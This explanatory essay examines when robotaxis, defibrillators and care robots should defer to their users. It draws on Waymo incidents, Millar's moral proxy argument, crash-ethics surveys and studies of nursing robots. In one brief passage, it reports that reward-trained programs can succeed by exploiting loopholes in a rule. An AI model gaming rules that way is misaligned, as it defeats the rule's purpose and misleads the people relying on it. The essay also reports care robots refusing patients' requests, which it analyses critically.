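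Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The agents do not watch particular cars for trouble and give advice only when the software requests it, so a passenger's plea does not by itself prompt anyone to suggest a way out. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, contact with the police, and passengers involved in either.

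That team has one tool for moving a car. If a Waymo has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, but only after they have exhausted every other option and if the car's software grants them access.

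People at the scene can do more than anyone at a distance. Waymo's roadside staff can unlock a stranded car from outside and get into the driver's seat. During a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer got into a Waymo after about 30 seconds, spent nearly a minute on the line with the company to disengage the software, and then drove the car into a parking garage (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026).

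Companies could give remote staff more control, but remote staff make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its software rejects unsafe suggestions, but it did not do so in that case. An agent who wrongly told a car that the road ahead was clear of people could cause far more harm.

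### Cars that stop for hostile people

In September 2024, Amina V. was riding in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man stepped in front of the car at a red light. He left and came back with a second man, and they stood in front of the car and demanded her phone number. She repeatedly asked them to move. They left after a few minutes, but the car didn't move until she pressed the support button, she told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. The support staff seemed to know about the problem already, and the car set off at about the time they spoke to her.

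There was an obvious reason for the car to stay still while the men were in front of it, but nobody has explained why it stayed there afterwards. If the software was waiting for advice, a quicker answer would have shortened her ordeal without changing how the car responds to pedestrians.

Doug Fulop's request in January 2026 got further than hers. He reached support during the attack, but company policy kept the staff from directing the car away.

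Two men attacked Sherman Watson on 9 May 2026 at the corner of Pierce and Lombard streets. According to the AI Incident Database, the car stayed still after one of them grabbed the bumper, and the men climbed on it. Barmann reports that Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered. Watson later said the glass may have cut him, and he sought therapy.

Support declined Watson's request to move the car, but staff might not have been able to move it even if they had agreed. They can only suggest a path to the software, which would presumably have rejected any path as unsafe while a man was holding the bumper. Letting staff agree to such requests would therefore achieve little unless Waymo also changed which paths the software accepts.

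In a help page published in 2024, Waymo told passengers who felt threatened to call 911 and warned that the car might stay stopped until the police arrived. Fulop's call also showed that staff will not make a car drive away while someone is standing near it.

There are good reasons for this policy. A car that pulls away from a person leaning on it can knock them down or run over them, and a remote worker looking through the car's cameras may not be able to tell an attacker from someone who is drunk or asking for help. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The collision led to the end of Cruise's commercial service in the city.

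Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that passengers also cannot order a car to break traffic laws, for example by driving at somebody in self-defence. A passenger with that power could also use it against people who were doing nothing wrong, such as protesters on a crossing.

These reasons justify a ban on driving at people, but they do not justify everything that happened to Watson. He could not sound the horn, although it would have hurt nobody and might have brought help. Reversing can also be safe when the road behind is clear and nobody is touching the car. In another San Francisco case, two drivers in a road-rage dispute blocked an intersection at about 2 a.m. and threw things out of their cars. The Waymo behind them, carrying a restaurant server named Madelline, waited for the road to clear, whereas a human driver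 might have turned off.

Koopman doubts that call-centre staff should drive cars out of danger remotely, because it may be too late by the time they work out what is happening. An incident from October 2024 supports his view. A man tried to get into a Waymo at a red light, took out what looked like a knife and walked away before the passenger had time to call anyone. But the attacks in the Fulop and Watson cases lasted about six and about ten minutes, which is long enough for trained staff to look at the cameras and decide whether to move the car.

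In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Koopman suggests that a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better. He adds that the industry isn't ready to answer the questions of responsibility this would raise. If a specialist drove off and broke an attacker's leg, somebody would have to decide whether the specialist, Waymo or the passenger who requested the move should pay.

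Reports often describe these passengers as "trapped", which can mean that the doors would not open or that it was too dangerous to get out. Gazetteer SF mentions a video in which men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo. The bystander who filmed it said the women inside got out and then could not get back in, so that car's doors did open from the inside. Being able to open the door does little to help a passenger surrounded by attackers, and in 2024 Waymo advised passengers to stay inside with their seat belts fastened if a car stopped unexpectedly.

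Some passengers still prefer a car without a driver. Stephanie chose Waymo because she felt safer without "some strange man" at the wheel. After the men followed her, she said she would feel safe riding in one by day but might want somebody else in the car at night. Madelline wanted more control over the route but still preferred Waymo to Uber and Lyft because some of their drivers made her uncomfortable. Putting human drivers back in the cars would exchange one risk for another, because a driver can rescue a passenger but can also be the person the passenger fears.

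### Cars that take the wrong path

A robotaxi can also act against its passenger's wishes when there is no attacker and no pedestrian to protect. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) describes how Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant, was on his way to the airport in Phoenix when his Waymo began driving in circles around a car park. A support agent told him through the car's speakers that there might be a "routing issue" and told him to use his app. She said she was trying to pull the car over but had no option to control it. The car circled eight times, and the problem took five to seven minutes to solve.

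Nobody had any reason to want the car to keep circling. The agent accepted Johns's request but could not carry it out quickly. The way remote assistance works may have contributed to the failure, since the software requests advice when it detects an ambiguous situation, and a car following a faulty route may not detect one. A reliable stop command for passengers and staff would fix this kind of failure, with little risk to others in a car park.

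Johns said that Waymo refunded his fare afterwards but never got in touch, while Waymo told CNN that it had tried to contact him and left a voicemail. Johns suspected that the agent was a machine because she avoided his specific questions, but he had no way of checking.

Elliot Slade was in more danger in May 2026. He and his fiancé were about five minutes into a trip along Highway 101 when their Waymo drove through the cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car chased them, and Slade recalls in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that someone was shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

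Waymo programs its cars to pull over when they recognise police sirens and lights, so on Slade's account the car failed to follow a police order as well as frightening its passengers. ABC7 does not mention whether he pressed "Pull over", and the software might not have found a safe spot in a construction zone anyway. Records show seven such cases on Bay Area roads on one day that month. Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and restricted its use of freeways while it worked on improvements.

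### When the company calls the emergency services

Sleeping passengers present the opposite problem, because staff have to act without knowing what the passenger wants. Firefighters woke Ditto Kasendar in his robotaxi nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant, who couldn't shake him awake as a taxi driver could, had tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers before calling 911.

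Austin's emergency services call these passengers "sleepers". They recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months in the city, according to Insurance Journal's *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep* (2026). Company protocols often require staff to call 911 if a passenger does not respond, and the crews have to assume the passenger's life is in danger. Kasendar was fine, and most people in his position would presumably rather be left alone or woken gently, but a passenger who has overdosed may die if nobody comes.

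The protocol makes sense for the passengers, since an unwanted visit from firefighters harms them much less than a missed overdose would. The public bears most of the burden, because it pays for the crew and may have to wait longer for the next one. Waymo could make fewer calls by sending its own roadside staff to check on sleepers, at least where they could arrive as quickly as an ambulance.

In July 2026, Waymo disabled a car and called the police on its two 15-year-old riders because they had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns out of it, according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026). The teenagers presumably wanted to continue their ride, but people on the street could not know that the guns were toys.

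Waymo could therefore stop a car against its passengers' wishes, but its staff would not or could not move one for Fulop or Watson. This reflects a common design principle that a self-driving car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition when its software cannot continue safely, usually by pulling off the road and stopping. Stopping reduces the risk of a collision, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a man with a hammer and may increase it.

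### How often it happens

Waymo described incidents like Amina's as "exceedingly rare" in 2024, when it gave about 100,000 rides a week. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000. If the number of incidents per ride had stayed the same, there would now be at least four times as many incidents each week, and they could appear often in the news while remaining very unlikely on any given ride.

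News reports are a poor guide to how often this happens. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 854*, which covers Amina's ride, lists eight press reports, while the entry on the much more violent attack on Watson lists one. Amina had filmed what happened and posted the video online. A passenger who does neither may leave no public record, and some of the records that do exist contain little information. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica*, a summary written by software, gives almost no detail about passengers who got out in the street after their car took a wrong route and they could not override it.

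The company often holds the best evidence. Waymo declined to give Stephanie video that might show her pursuers' number plate. It also refused Watson's request for video because he had no proper legal justification. The police classified the attack on him as "malicious mischief" and, according to Barmann, cannot seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wants to press charges. Waymo says it responds to lawful requests from investigators.

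Markey's office asked the seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say. Their answers would have helped show how independent the software is, but not how often passengers ask for something and don't get it. Working that out would require Waymo to publish how many passengers asked support to move, stop or reroute a car, how many got what they wanted, and how long it took.

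The figures for crashes are much better. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million miles without a driver. Small faults in the comparison would be unlikely to explain a difference that large. For most passengers, the reduction in crashes probably matters more than the risk of an attack, since crashes cause serious injury far more often than strangers who surround taxis do.

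However, the crash figures don't measure how well Waymo treats threatened passengers. An attack on a stationary car is not a crash, so the figure would stay at 90 percent even if such attacks became common. If Waymo let its cars push past attackers, passengers might be safer, but any injured attacker would count against the company's record. A fairer comparison would cover every injury and threat passengers experience on a journey, including assaults by human taxi drivers.

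### Driver assistance that a driver can override

In an ordinary car, a driver who disagrees with the software can still use the steering wheel and pedals. Europe's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, lets the driver override both speed assistance and automatic braking.

Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the legal limit, which it gets from a camera that reads road signs, from digital maps, or from both. When the driver exceeds the limit, the car may give a visual and audible warning, vibrate, push back against the driver's foot through the accelerator, or reduce engine power, depending on which response the manufacturer chose. The driver can still go faster by pressing the pedal harder. Drivers can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The EU has required it in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since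 July 2024.

The override allows for mistakes by the software as well as for drivers in a hurry. If a camera read a 50 km/h sign on a side road while the car was on a motorway with a limit of 120, a car that enforced the lower limit would obstruct the traffic behind it. But people can also use the override to speed. In British trials run by the University of Leeds, the drivers who stood to gain most from a speed limiter were the ones who tended to override it.

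Automatic emergency braking intervenes more forcefully but much less often. When sensors detect an obstacle ahead, the car warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not react in time. The EU requires this too, and since July 2026 every new car must be able to brake for pedestrians and cyclists. The driver must be able to override the braking, typically by pressing the accelerator hard. The driver can switch the system off only through a deliberate sequence of actions, and it also comes back on at the next start.

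The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, checked whether driver-assistance systems were switched on in cars brought to dealerships for servicing. It reported in 2018 that front crash prevention was on in 93 percent of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping systems were on in only 51 percent. Drivers seem more likely to turn off a system that bothers them on every trip than one that rarely intervenes.

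Speed assistance is more like lane-keeping in this respect, since many drivers exceed a limit every day. The same method would not work for it in Europe, because the system switches itself back on, so a parked car would not show whether its owner turns it off every morning. Researchers would need records of trips. Those records should also distinguish drivers who switch the system off from drivers who leave it on and override it with the accelerator, because the second group still gets the warning.

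Giving a robotaxi passenger the same right to override would be difficult. A driver who presses the accelerator is supposed to be watching the road, holds a licence, and is legally responsible for what happens next. A robotaxi passenger may be drunk, asleep or 15 years old, and none of the companies requires passengers to know how to drive. Watson was awake and could see the men on his car, but Waymo gave him the same controls as it gave Kasendar.

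## When a machine should defer to the person

Doug Fulop could not get his robotaxi to drive off because Waymo had already decided what its staff may do when someone is standing near a car. Engineers and companies make many such decisions before a passenger gets in or a patient leaves the operating theatre. The philosopher Jason Millar argued in his doctoral thesis, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, that some of these decisions belong to the user. He based this on the standards medicine applies to people who decide on a patient's behalf.

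### The moral proxy argument

A moral proxy is a person or device that makes an ethical decision for somebody else. The usual example is a relative who decides whether an unconscious patient should have an operation. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, argues that devices are a proper subject of moral analysis, contrary to the common view that only people are. For example, the setting of a defibrillator's shock function determines whether the device will attempt resuscitation. Whoever chose the setting has answered a moral question for the patient, and the device carries out the decision as that person's proxy.

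Under medical standards, a good proxy passes on the patient's wishes and keeps their own preferences out of it, and a patient who can decide does not need a proxy. Engineers who fix a device's answer to a hard moral question about the user's own life are doing what paternalistic doctors once did when they decided for capable patients. Millar sees no reason to judge the engineers more leniently.

Millar's example for cars is the tunnel problem. In the version in his *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), Sarah is riding in a self-driving car along a single-lane mountain road. Just before a tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either carry on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Sarah. It carries on. Sarah might have preferred to die herself, but the engineers had already decided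 what the car would do before she got in.

Millar counts the car's design as paternalistic even if Sarah would have made the same choice as the engineers who programmed it, because they left her out of a decision about her own life. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the patient would have agreed, and Millar thinks the engineers wronged Sarah in the same way.

Millar's argument lets engineers make some choices without consulting users. He finds it acceptable, for example, that once a patient consents to a course of intensive care, the nurse can choose among many drugs without asking again. He wants closer scrutiny of designs that could do more harm. For the most serious choices, he thinks users should learn what the options mean and pick one, instead of receiving an unexplained default. One objection is that patients who could switch off their own defibrillators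 might do so by accident or in haste. Millar agrees that designers should guard against accidents, but he thinks a gatekeeper between a capable patient and the switch could be as objectionable as one between the patient and a human proxy.

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, so the term does not fit some of these cases well. It might describe a car that always protects Sarah, but not a car that swerves and kills her, or a company that limits what a care robot will fetch because it fears a lawsuit, a motive Millar suggests in another example. His complaint is stronger as an objection about authority, that someone else made a decision that belonged to the user. The argument then depends on showing that the decision did belong to the user.

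In 2014 the Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies robot design and policy, asked the public about the tunnel problem. Millar reports that 77 percent of respondents said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide what the car does. They were almost evenly split on whether users or lawmakers should decide. The poll supports his criticism of engineers much more clearly than it supports letting users decide. He also cautions designers against reading too much into such results.

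### When other people share the risk

A patient who refuses a ventilator risks their own life, but the child in the tunnel has as much at stake as Sarah and had no part in choosing her car's settings. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, make the similar objection that crash settings distribute risk among everyone who uses a public space. If drivers' separate choices added up to more deaths among cyclists or old people, those groups would have had no way to defend their interests. They therefore lean towards giving the final say to a parliament or government body that represents everyone.

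This objection is much stronger against letting Sarah tell the car to carry on than against letting her tell it to swerve. If she is alone in the car and asks it to swerve, only she bears the risk, much as a patient does by refusing treatment, whereas if she asks it to carry on, the child dies because of her choice. Millar's argument is therefore a good reason to let people sacrifice themselves, but a poor one for letting them sacrifice others. If Sarah had a friend in the back seat, she would need the friend's agreement to swerve.

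Among everyday driving decisions, the case for deferring to the passenger is strongest for the choice of route. Passengers may want to avoid a road for reasons the software cannot know, such as to protect their privacy, an example Santoni de Sio and Fossa give. Stephanie had an urgent reason not to be driven straight home, because a carload of men was following her through San Francisco. A longer route has little effect on other road users, so there is seldom a good reason to refuse. A city may still close a street to through traffic, and a passenger would have to accept that as any driver does.

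Whether a car should defer to a passenger about speed depends partly on whether the passenger wants to go slower or faster. Someone with a back injury who asks the car to take a bumpy road slowly mainly delays herself. Someone who wants to exceed the limit puts pedestrians at greater risk, and has little claim to be obeyed outside an emergency. Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that a speed control drivers could not override even in an emergency might be a problem for autonomy. European law avoids this by letting drivers override the speed limiter. If a robotaxi passenger could do the same, the software would have to take the passenger's word that there was an emergency.

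A passenger who asks to stop and get out also has a strong claim, since keeping people in a moving car against their will needs serious justification. The software should still choose where to stop, because a car that stops in a fast lane endangers the drivers behind it. A passenger who asks the car to drive away from somebody blocking it has a much weaker claim, because that person could be hurt. In ordinary thinking about self-defence, it matters that an attacker has created the danger and the child in the tunnel has not, but the car or its remote staff would have to be able to tell an attacker from a bystander.

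The case for deferring to the user is weakest for crash behaviour. The harm often falls on someone outside the car, there is no time to ask anyone, and users would have to choose months ahead without knowing who will be in the road. A fixed default may also be closer to what people want. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a survey in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake hard, whether or not this led to the best outcome. A car that follows this default doesn't need a ranking of whose life matters more.

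Giving up control of the car can also increase a person's freedom. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that full automation would let people who cannot drive because of a disability or old age travel alone. A right to take the wheel is useless to a blind passenger, who can influence the car only through settings and spoken requests. Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that choosing settings in advance gives people enough control over decisions that are morally theirs, so a car built for such passengers would also need to take requests during the journey.

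### If everyone chose their own crash setting

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers decide how their car resolves such dilemmas, instead of leaving it to the manufacturer. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) describes the main difficulty with the idea. If each person picks the selfish setting, society might end up worst off, while a mandatory setting that minimises harm would leave it better off.

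In a hypothetical city of a million people, everyone spends equal time riding in cars and walking. Every year there are ten crashes in which a car must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians. If every car minimises deaths, ten passengers die each year, and each resident's risk is 10 in a million. If every car protects its passenger, fifty pedestrians die, and the risk is 50 in a million.

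Suppose that every car minimises deaths and one resident switches hers to self-protection. She escapes the 10-in-a-million risk as a passenger, and her risk as a pedestrian stays the same because it depends on other people's cars. Switching would also help her if everyone else had already switched, since she would otherwise face the passenger's risk on top of the pedestrian's. Every resident has the same incentive, so free choice leads to five times as many deaths, an outcome they would all have voted against.

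The vote would be less one-sided in a real city. A person who drives everywhere and rarely walks would be better off if all cars protected their passengers, and a person who cannot afford a car would be much worse off. One compromise would be a knob that lets passengers accept more risk than the law requires but not shift risk onto others. This would keep the part of Millar's argument that the objection about the child does not refute.

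### What people want for others and for themselves

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, looked for this conflict in six online surveys of Americans, each with 182 to 451 participants. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants' median answer on how cars should be programmed was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). Approval depended heavily on how many people would be saved, and averaged 23 percent when a sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

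Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In one survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy different cars. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers. In another survey, they divided 100 points among several crash algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

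A law could remove the temptation to protect oneself, but the participants did not want one. Average agreement with legally enforced sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law meant to save lives in rare crashes could cause more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

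That concern applies mainly to private buyers. A robotaxi passenger doesn't buy the car and may never learn how the company has set it, so the company makes the choice that Bonnefon and colleagues put to consumers. The participants imagined crashes whose outcomes were certain, in cars that none of them could yet buy. The researchers warned that such early opinions might not last.

Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China and also found that their preferences about how to design cars differed significantly from their preferences about which to buy. In an experiment in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, each participant took the point of view of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those in the pedestrian's position were the most willing to sacrifice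 the passenger, and those in the passenger's position were the least willing. All three groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but those in the passenger's position remained somewhat reluctant.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that Bonnefon and colleagues had produced the gap between the car people judge more moral and the car they would spend money on by asking them to imagine themselves only as passengers. In one of their experiments, 300 people read about a car heading for ten pedestrians. Some were told that they were the passenger, and others that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Participants then split an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve to save the pedestrians and one that would not. Reminding people of both roles removed the gap, and they were willing to spend more on the car they judged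 more moral.

This is useful evidence about what people would accept as a common rule, but it may not predict what they would buy. Someone choosing a car knows that she will usually be inside it when it crashes, and that her safety on foot depends on the cars her neighbours have bought. Participants in the version with two possible roles are closer to the position of a voter. Together, the studies suggest that people might support a law protecting pedestrians if they thought of themselves as pedestrians too, but that if they had a knob, they would be tempted to set it to favour passengers.

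### Nurses, robots and unwilling patients

The risk of refusing medicine usually falls on the patient, so the case for deference should be stronger in a hospital than on a road. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied how people judge nurses who do or do not defer to the patient. In their story, set in 2035, a patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine, and the chief physician tells the nurse, Lena, that the patient must have it. Lena knows from experience that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. She either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. In another version, the nurse is a robot that has the same information from its database.

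An anthropologist read 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, the story of the robot forcing the medicine on a patient. Aversion and fear were common reactions. Many residents thought so much about the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would understand what she was doing to the patient. Others said they could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons. Two thirds blamed the supervising doctor or the programmer for what the robot did. The residents saw the robot as a cold machine they could not negotiate with or rely on.

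In four experiments, other participants each read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on a seven-point scale, using ten statements, including that it was morally right and that it respected the patient's rights. The first experiment, with 135 visitors to a public library, varied only the type of nurse and the decision. The robot scored 0.97 points lower than the human for forcing the medicine, but the two scored about the same for respecting the refusal.

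The later experiments tested other explanations for the gap. People might assume that robots are bad at their jobs, so 981 online participants read that the nurse was either competent or prone to mistakes. The robot still scored 0.58 points lower than the human when the nurses were competent, and 0.68 lower when they were error-prone. In an experiment with 267 library visitors, the researchers varied whether the patient died of a sudden illness the next day. The gap was 0.70 points if the patient died and 0.56 if not. In the last experiment, with 500 people online, replacing the human doctor with an AI made no clear difference to the gap.

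On average, people disapproved of forced medication by both human and robot nurses, and the difference between the two was fairly small. The decision to use force accounted for 3 to 17 percent of the variation in ratings after allowing for the other factors, and the extra penalty for robots accounted for 2 to 6 percent. Laakasuo and colleagues report 2,150 participants across the experiments, but the samples they describe add up to 2,103, of whom 1,883 were included in the analysis.

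Incompetent human nurses were an exception, scoring 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for respecting the refusal. Participants apparently trusted a nurse's judgement less when the nurse made constant mistakes. They did not make this exception for incompetent robots.

The story favours the patient, which limits what the results can show. Participants learn that the medicine is not essential, and might have judged differently if the patient would have died without it. They do not learn whether the patient had decision-making capacity, which is among the first things a real nurse would need to know. Respecting the patient also always meant disobeying a doctor, so some participants may just have liked robots that can question an order, as the researchers acknowledge. To separate this preference from support for the patient's refusal, a study would need a version in which the doctor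 tells the nurse to respect the refusal and the nurse uses force anyway.

A care robot can also go against a person's wishes by refusing to help. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports another Open Roboethics poll, with 325 responses, about two patients. Emma is an alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack is severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke, and asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly divided.

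The respondents were readers who chose to answer an online poll about robots, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public and weaker evidence about people who depend on carers. "At least some of the time" also covers everything from an occasional drink to a bottle a day. The shift between the two ownership questions is more informative than either percentage, because the same people answered both.

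The moral proxy argument implies that ownership should matter much less than it did to these respondents. Owning its operating tables does not give a hospital the right to decide who has surgery. However, a nurse who refuses to buy gin for a patient does not touch the patient or take anything away, so the right to refuse treatment does not settle the matter. Millar discusses a similar patient, Mia, who has broken her pelvis and whose care robot stops serving her alcohol. She would fetch a drink herself if she could walk, so the robot's refusal in effect bans her from drinking. One respondent to the poll suggested that the patient and the doctor should program the robot together, which would at least give Emma a say while she was sober.

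### Capacity, risk, reversibility and urgency

Whether a machine should obey Emma depends partly on her state at the time, because a confused person's request lacks the authority of a capable person's. The public seems to recognise this. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's views of a care robot that overrode a patient varied with the patient's condition, which ranged from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia.

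Machines are badly placed to assess capacity, meaning a person's mental ability to make a decision. A patient needs a doctor to get an operation, but *The heart of the matter* notes that there is rarely anyone between a user and a device. Joe, the heart patient in its fictional case, has early dementia. He asks his cardiologist to turn off his defibrillator at the next visit, then changes his mind at home. The wait for the appointment gives him time to reconsider, but a switch in a phone app would have turned the device off at once. A reasonable design would presume capacity, as English law does, and bring in a human when the person shows signs of confusion and the stakes are high.

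Even a fully capable person has authority only over certain risks. If Emma's drinking endangers nobody else, her considered choice should normally prevail over her doctor's advice. Her capacity would not matter if she asked a car to drive her home at twice the speed limit, because the speed would endanger others. Many requests fall in between. Letting a robotaxi passenger sleep mainly risks the passenger's own life, but it also ties up a car that others are waiting for. The greater the share of the risk that falls on other people, the stronger the reason to follow a rule that they had some say in.

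When it isn't clear what someone wants or whether they are capable of deciding, the better course is usually the one that is easier to undo. A car circling a car park can stop and set off again a minute later, so nobody needed to examine Mike Johns's reasons for wanting it to stop. A nurse who holds back an inessential medicine can give it an hour later, but cannot take back an injection. Inaction can also be irreversible. If a defibrillator fails to treat ventricular fibrillation, the patient dies, so it makes sense for the device to give shocks unless the patient has decided against them.

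Urgency limits how much a machine or its operator can find out before acting. During the attack on Fulop's car, there was time to talk to him. In the tunnel there is no time to ask Sarah, so the car must follow either a default or a wish she stated before the journey, when she could not know about the child. An emergency can justify treating a patient whose wishes are unknown, but not ignoring a valid refusal the clinician knows about, because the patient made that refusal with such an emergency in mind.

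## Why fixed rules handle these conflicts badly

A fixed rule accounts for a patient's capacity, the risk to other people or the chance of undoing a mistake only if the designers wrote these into its condition. Such rules can fail in six ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### Exceptions nobody wrote down

Drivers learn to wait at a red light until it turns green, but a driver who keeps waiting at a light stuck on red obeys the rule and defeats its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), who study how robots could follow norms, use this example to argue that norms have unstated limits that competent people grasp. They call what people grasp in such cases the "spirit" of a norm. Similarly, nobody should keep queueing in a shop while the fire alarm rings.

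Arnold and Scheutz also describe a real failure of this kind in Pittsburgh. A delivery robot stopped in the middle of the dropped kerb while waiting at a crossing and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to cross.

Designers can add an exception for every case they think of, but each yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of cases. Suppose a designer lists ten circumstances for a stationary robotaxi, including whether a person is in front of it, whether that person is hostile, whether the road behind is clear and whether the passenger has asked to leave. That gives 1,024 cases. Some cannot occur, such as those with a hostile person in front of the car but no person there, but hundreds remain.

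The designer needs fewer than 1,024 rules because one rule can cover many cases. "Stay still if a person is in front" depends on one circumstance and covers 512 cases. An exception could let the car reverse if the person is hostile, the road behind is clear and the passenger has asked to leave. That exception depends on three more circumstances and changes the answer in 64 of the 512 cases.

The greater difficulty is that the list can leave out a circumstance that matters. For example, a car that reversed under this exception could drag somebody who was holding the bumper. Adding that circumstance raises the number of cases to 2,048, and the list may still be incomplete. Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that more detail always helps. If a norm applies inside a shop but not outside, a vague definition of the doorway might work better than one in inches.

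### Rules that clash, and rankings that suit only some cases

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo had also programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were holding it up, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo reported the fault to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but no collisions.

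Both features had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. Testing each rule alone would probably not have revealed the clash, because it appeared only when both were triggered. Ten rules make 45 pairs that might clash, and a hundred make 4,950.

Waymo's correction ranked staying still for the bus above getting out of its way. That order is right in nearly every case, because a child crossing the road could die, while the bus would lose only a little time. For other pairs of rules, the right order depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a care home ranks its residents' safety above their privacy. If a woman has fallen in the bathroom and does not answer, the home's robot should go in. But under the same ranking, the robot would also walk in on her to warn her about a damp patch on the floor. Under the reverse ranking, it would stay out in both cases, leaving her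 lying there after a fall. The home could put safety first only when the harm is serious, but then the robot would have to estimate how serious it is, which a fixed ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

A May 2026 recall may be a real example. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a lane too flooded to cross might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. But a car can lose control in deep water, and that danger should have outweighed the risk of stopping. Better detection would not have been enough, since the car had already detected the water.

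### Stand-in facts, exploitation and differing wishes

The rule that kept Fulop's robotaxi from moving depended on whether somebody was close to the car, but the important fact was that the man was attacking it. When a machine cannot measure the fact that matters, designers often have to use one it can measure instead. A defibrillator, for example, measures the heart's rhythm because it cannot measure whether a shock would do the patient any good.

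It would be hard to add an exception for attackers to a rule that stops the car whenever a person is near. Suppose one in 10,000 people who stand in front of a robotaxi is an attacker, and the software flags every attacker but also 1 percent of innocent people. Among 10,000 people, it would flag the attacker and about 100 others. If the car pushed forward each time, it would endanger about 100 innocent people for every passenger it rescued. Sounding the horn at them would do little harm, so software this accurate could justify an exception that allows the horn, but not one that allows the car to push forward.

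People can also exploit a rule once they know a machine will obey it. Attackers have held robotaxis in place by standing in front of them. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what would happen if someone other than a police officer waved a car through a red light.

Sometimes the one who is supposed to follow a rule exploits it. Arnold and Scheutz imagine an unattended plate of cookies with a sign that reads "Take One". Someone who had invited others could let each of them take a cookie, then carry off the plate and the remaining cookies, technically without taking more than one. Arnold and Scheutz note that programs trained by reward and punishment can succeed by finding such loopholes.

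Even a rule that nobody exploits treats people who want different things the same way. Goldstein's study included 27 patients whose doctors had discussed deactivating their defibrillators. A hospital that turned off all 27 devices would have gone against the wishes of up to six patients or families, and one that left them all on would have gone against the wishes of 21. This failure is the easiest to fix, because the hospital can ask and then set each device accordingly. A robotaxi company could likewise ask passengers when they book how long to let them sleep before calling for help.

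### The freeway ban and recalls of November 2026

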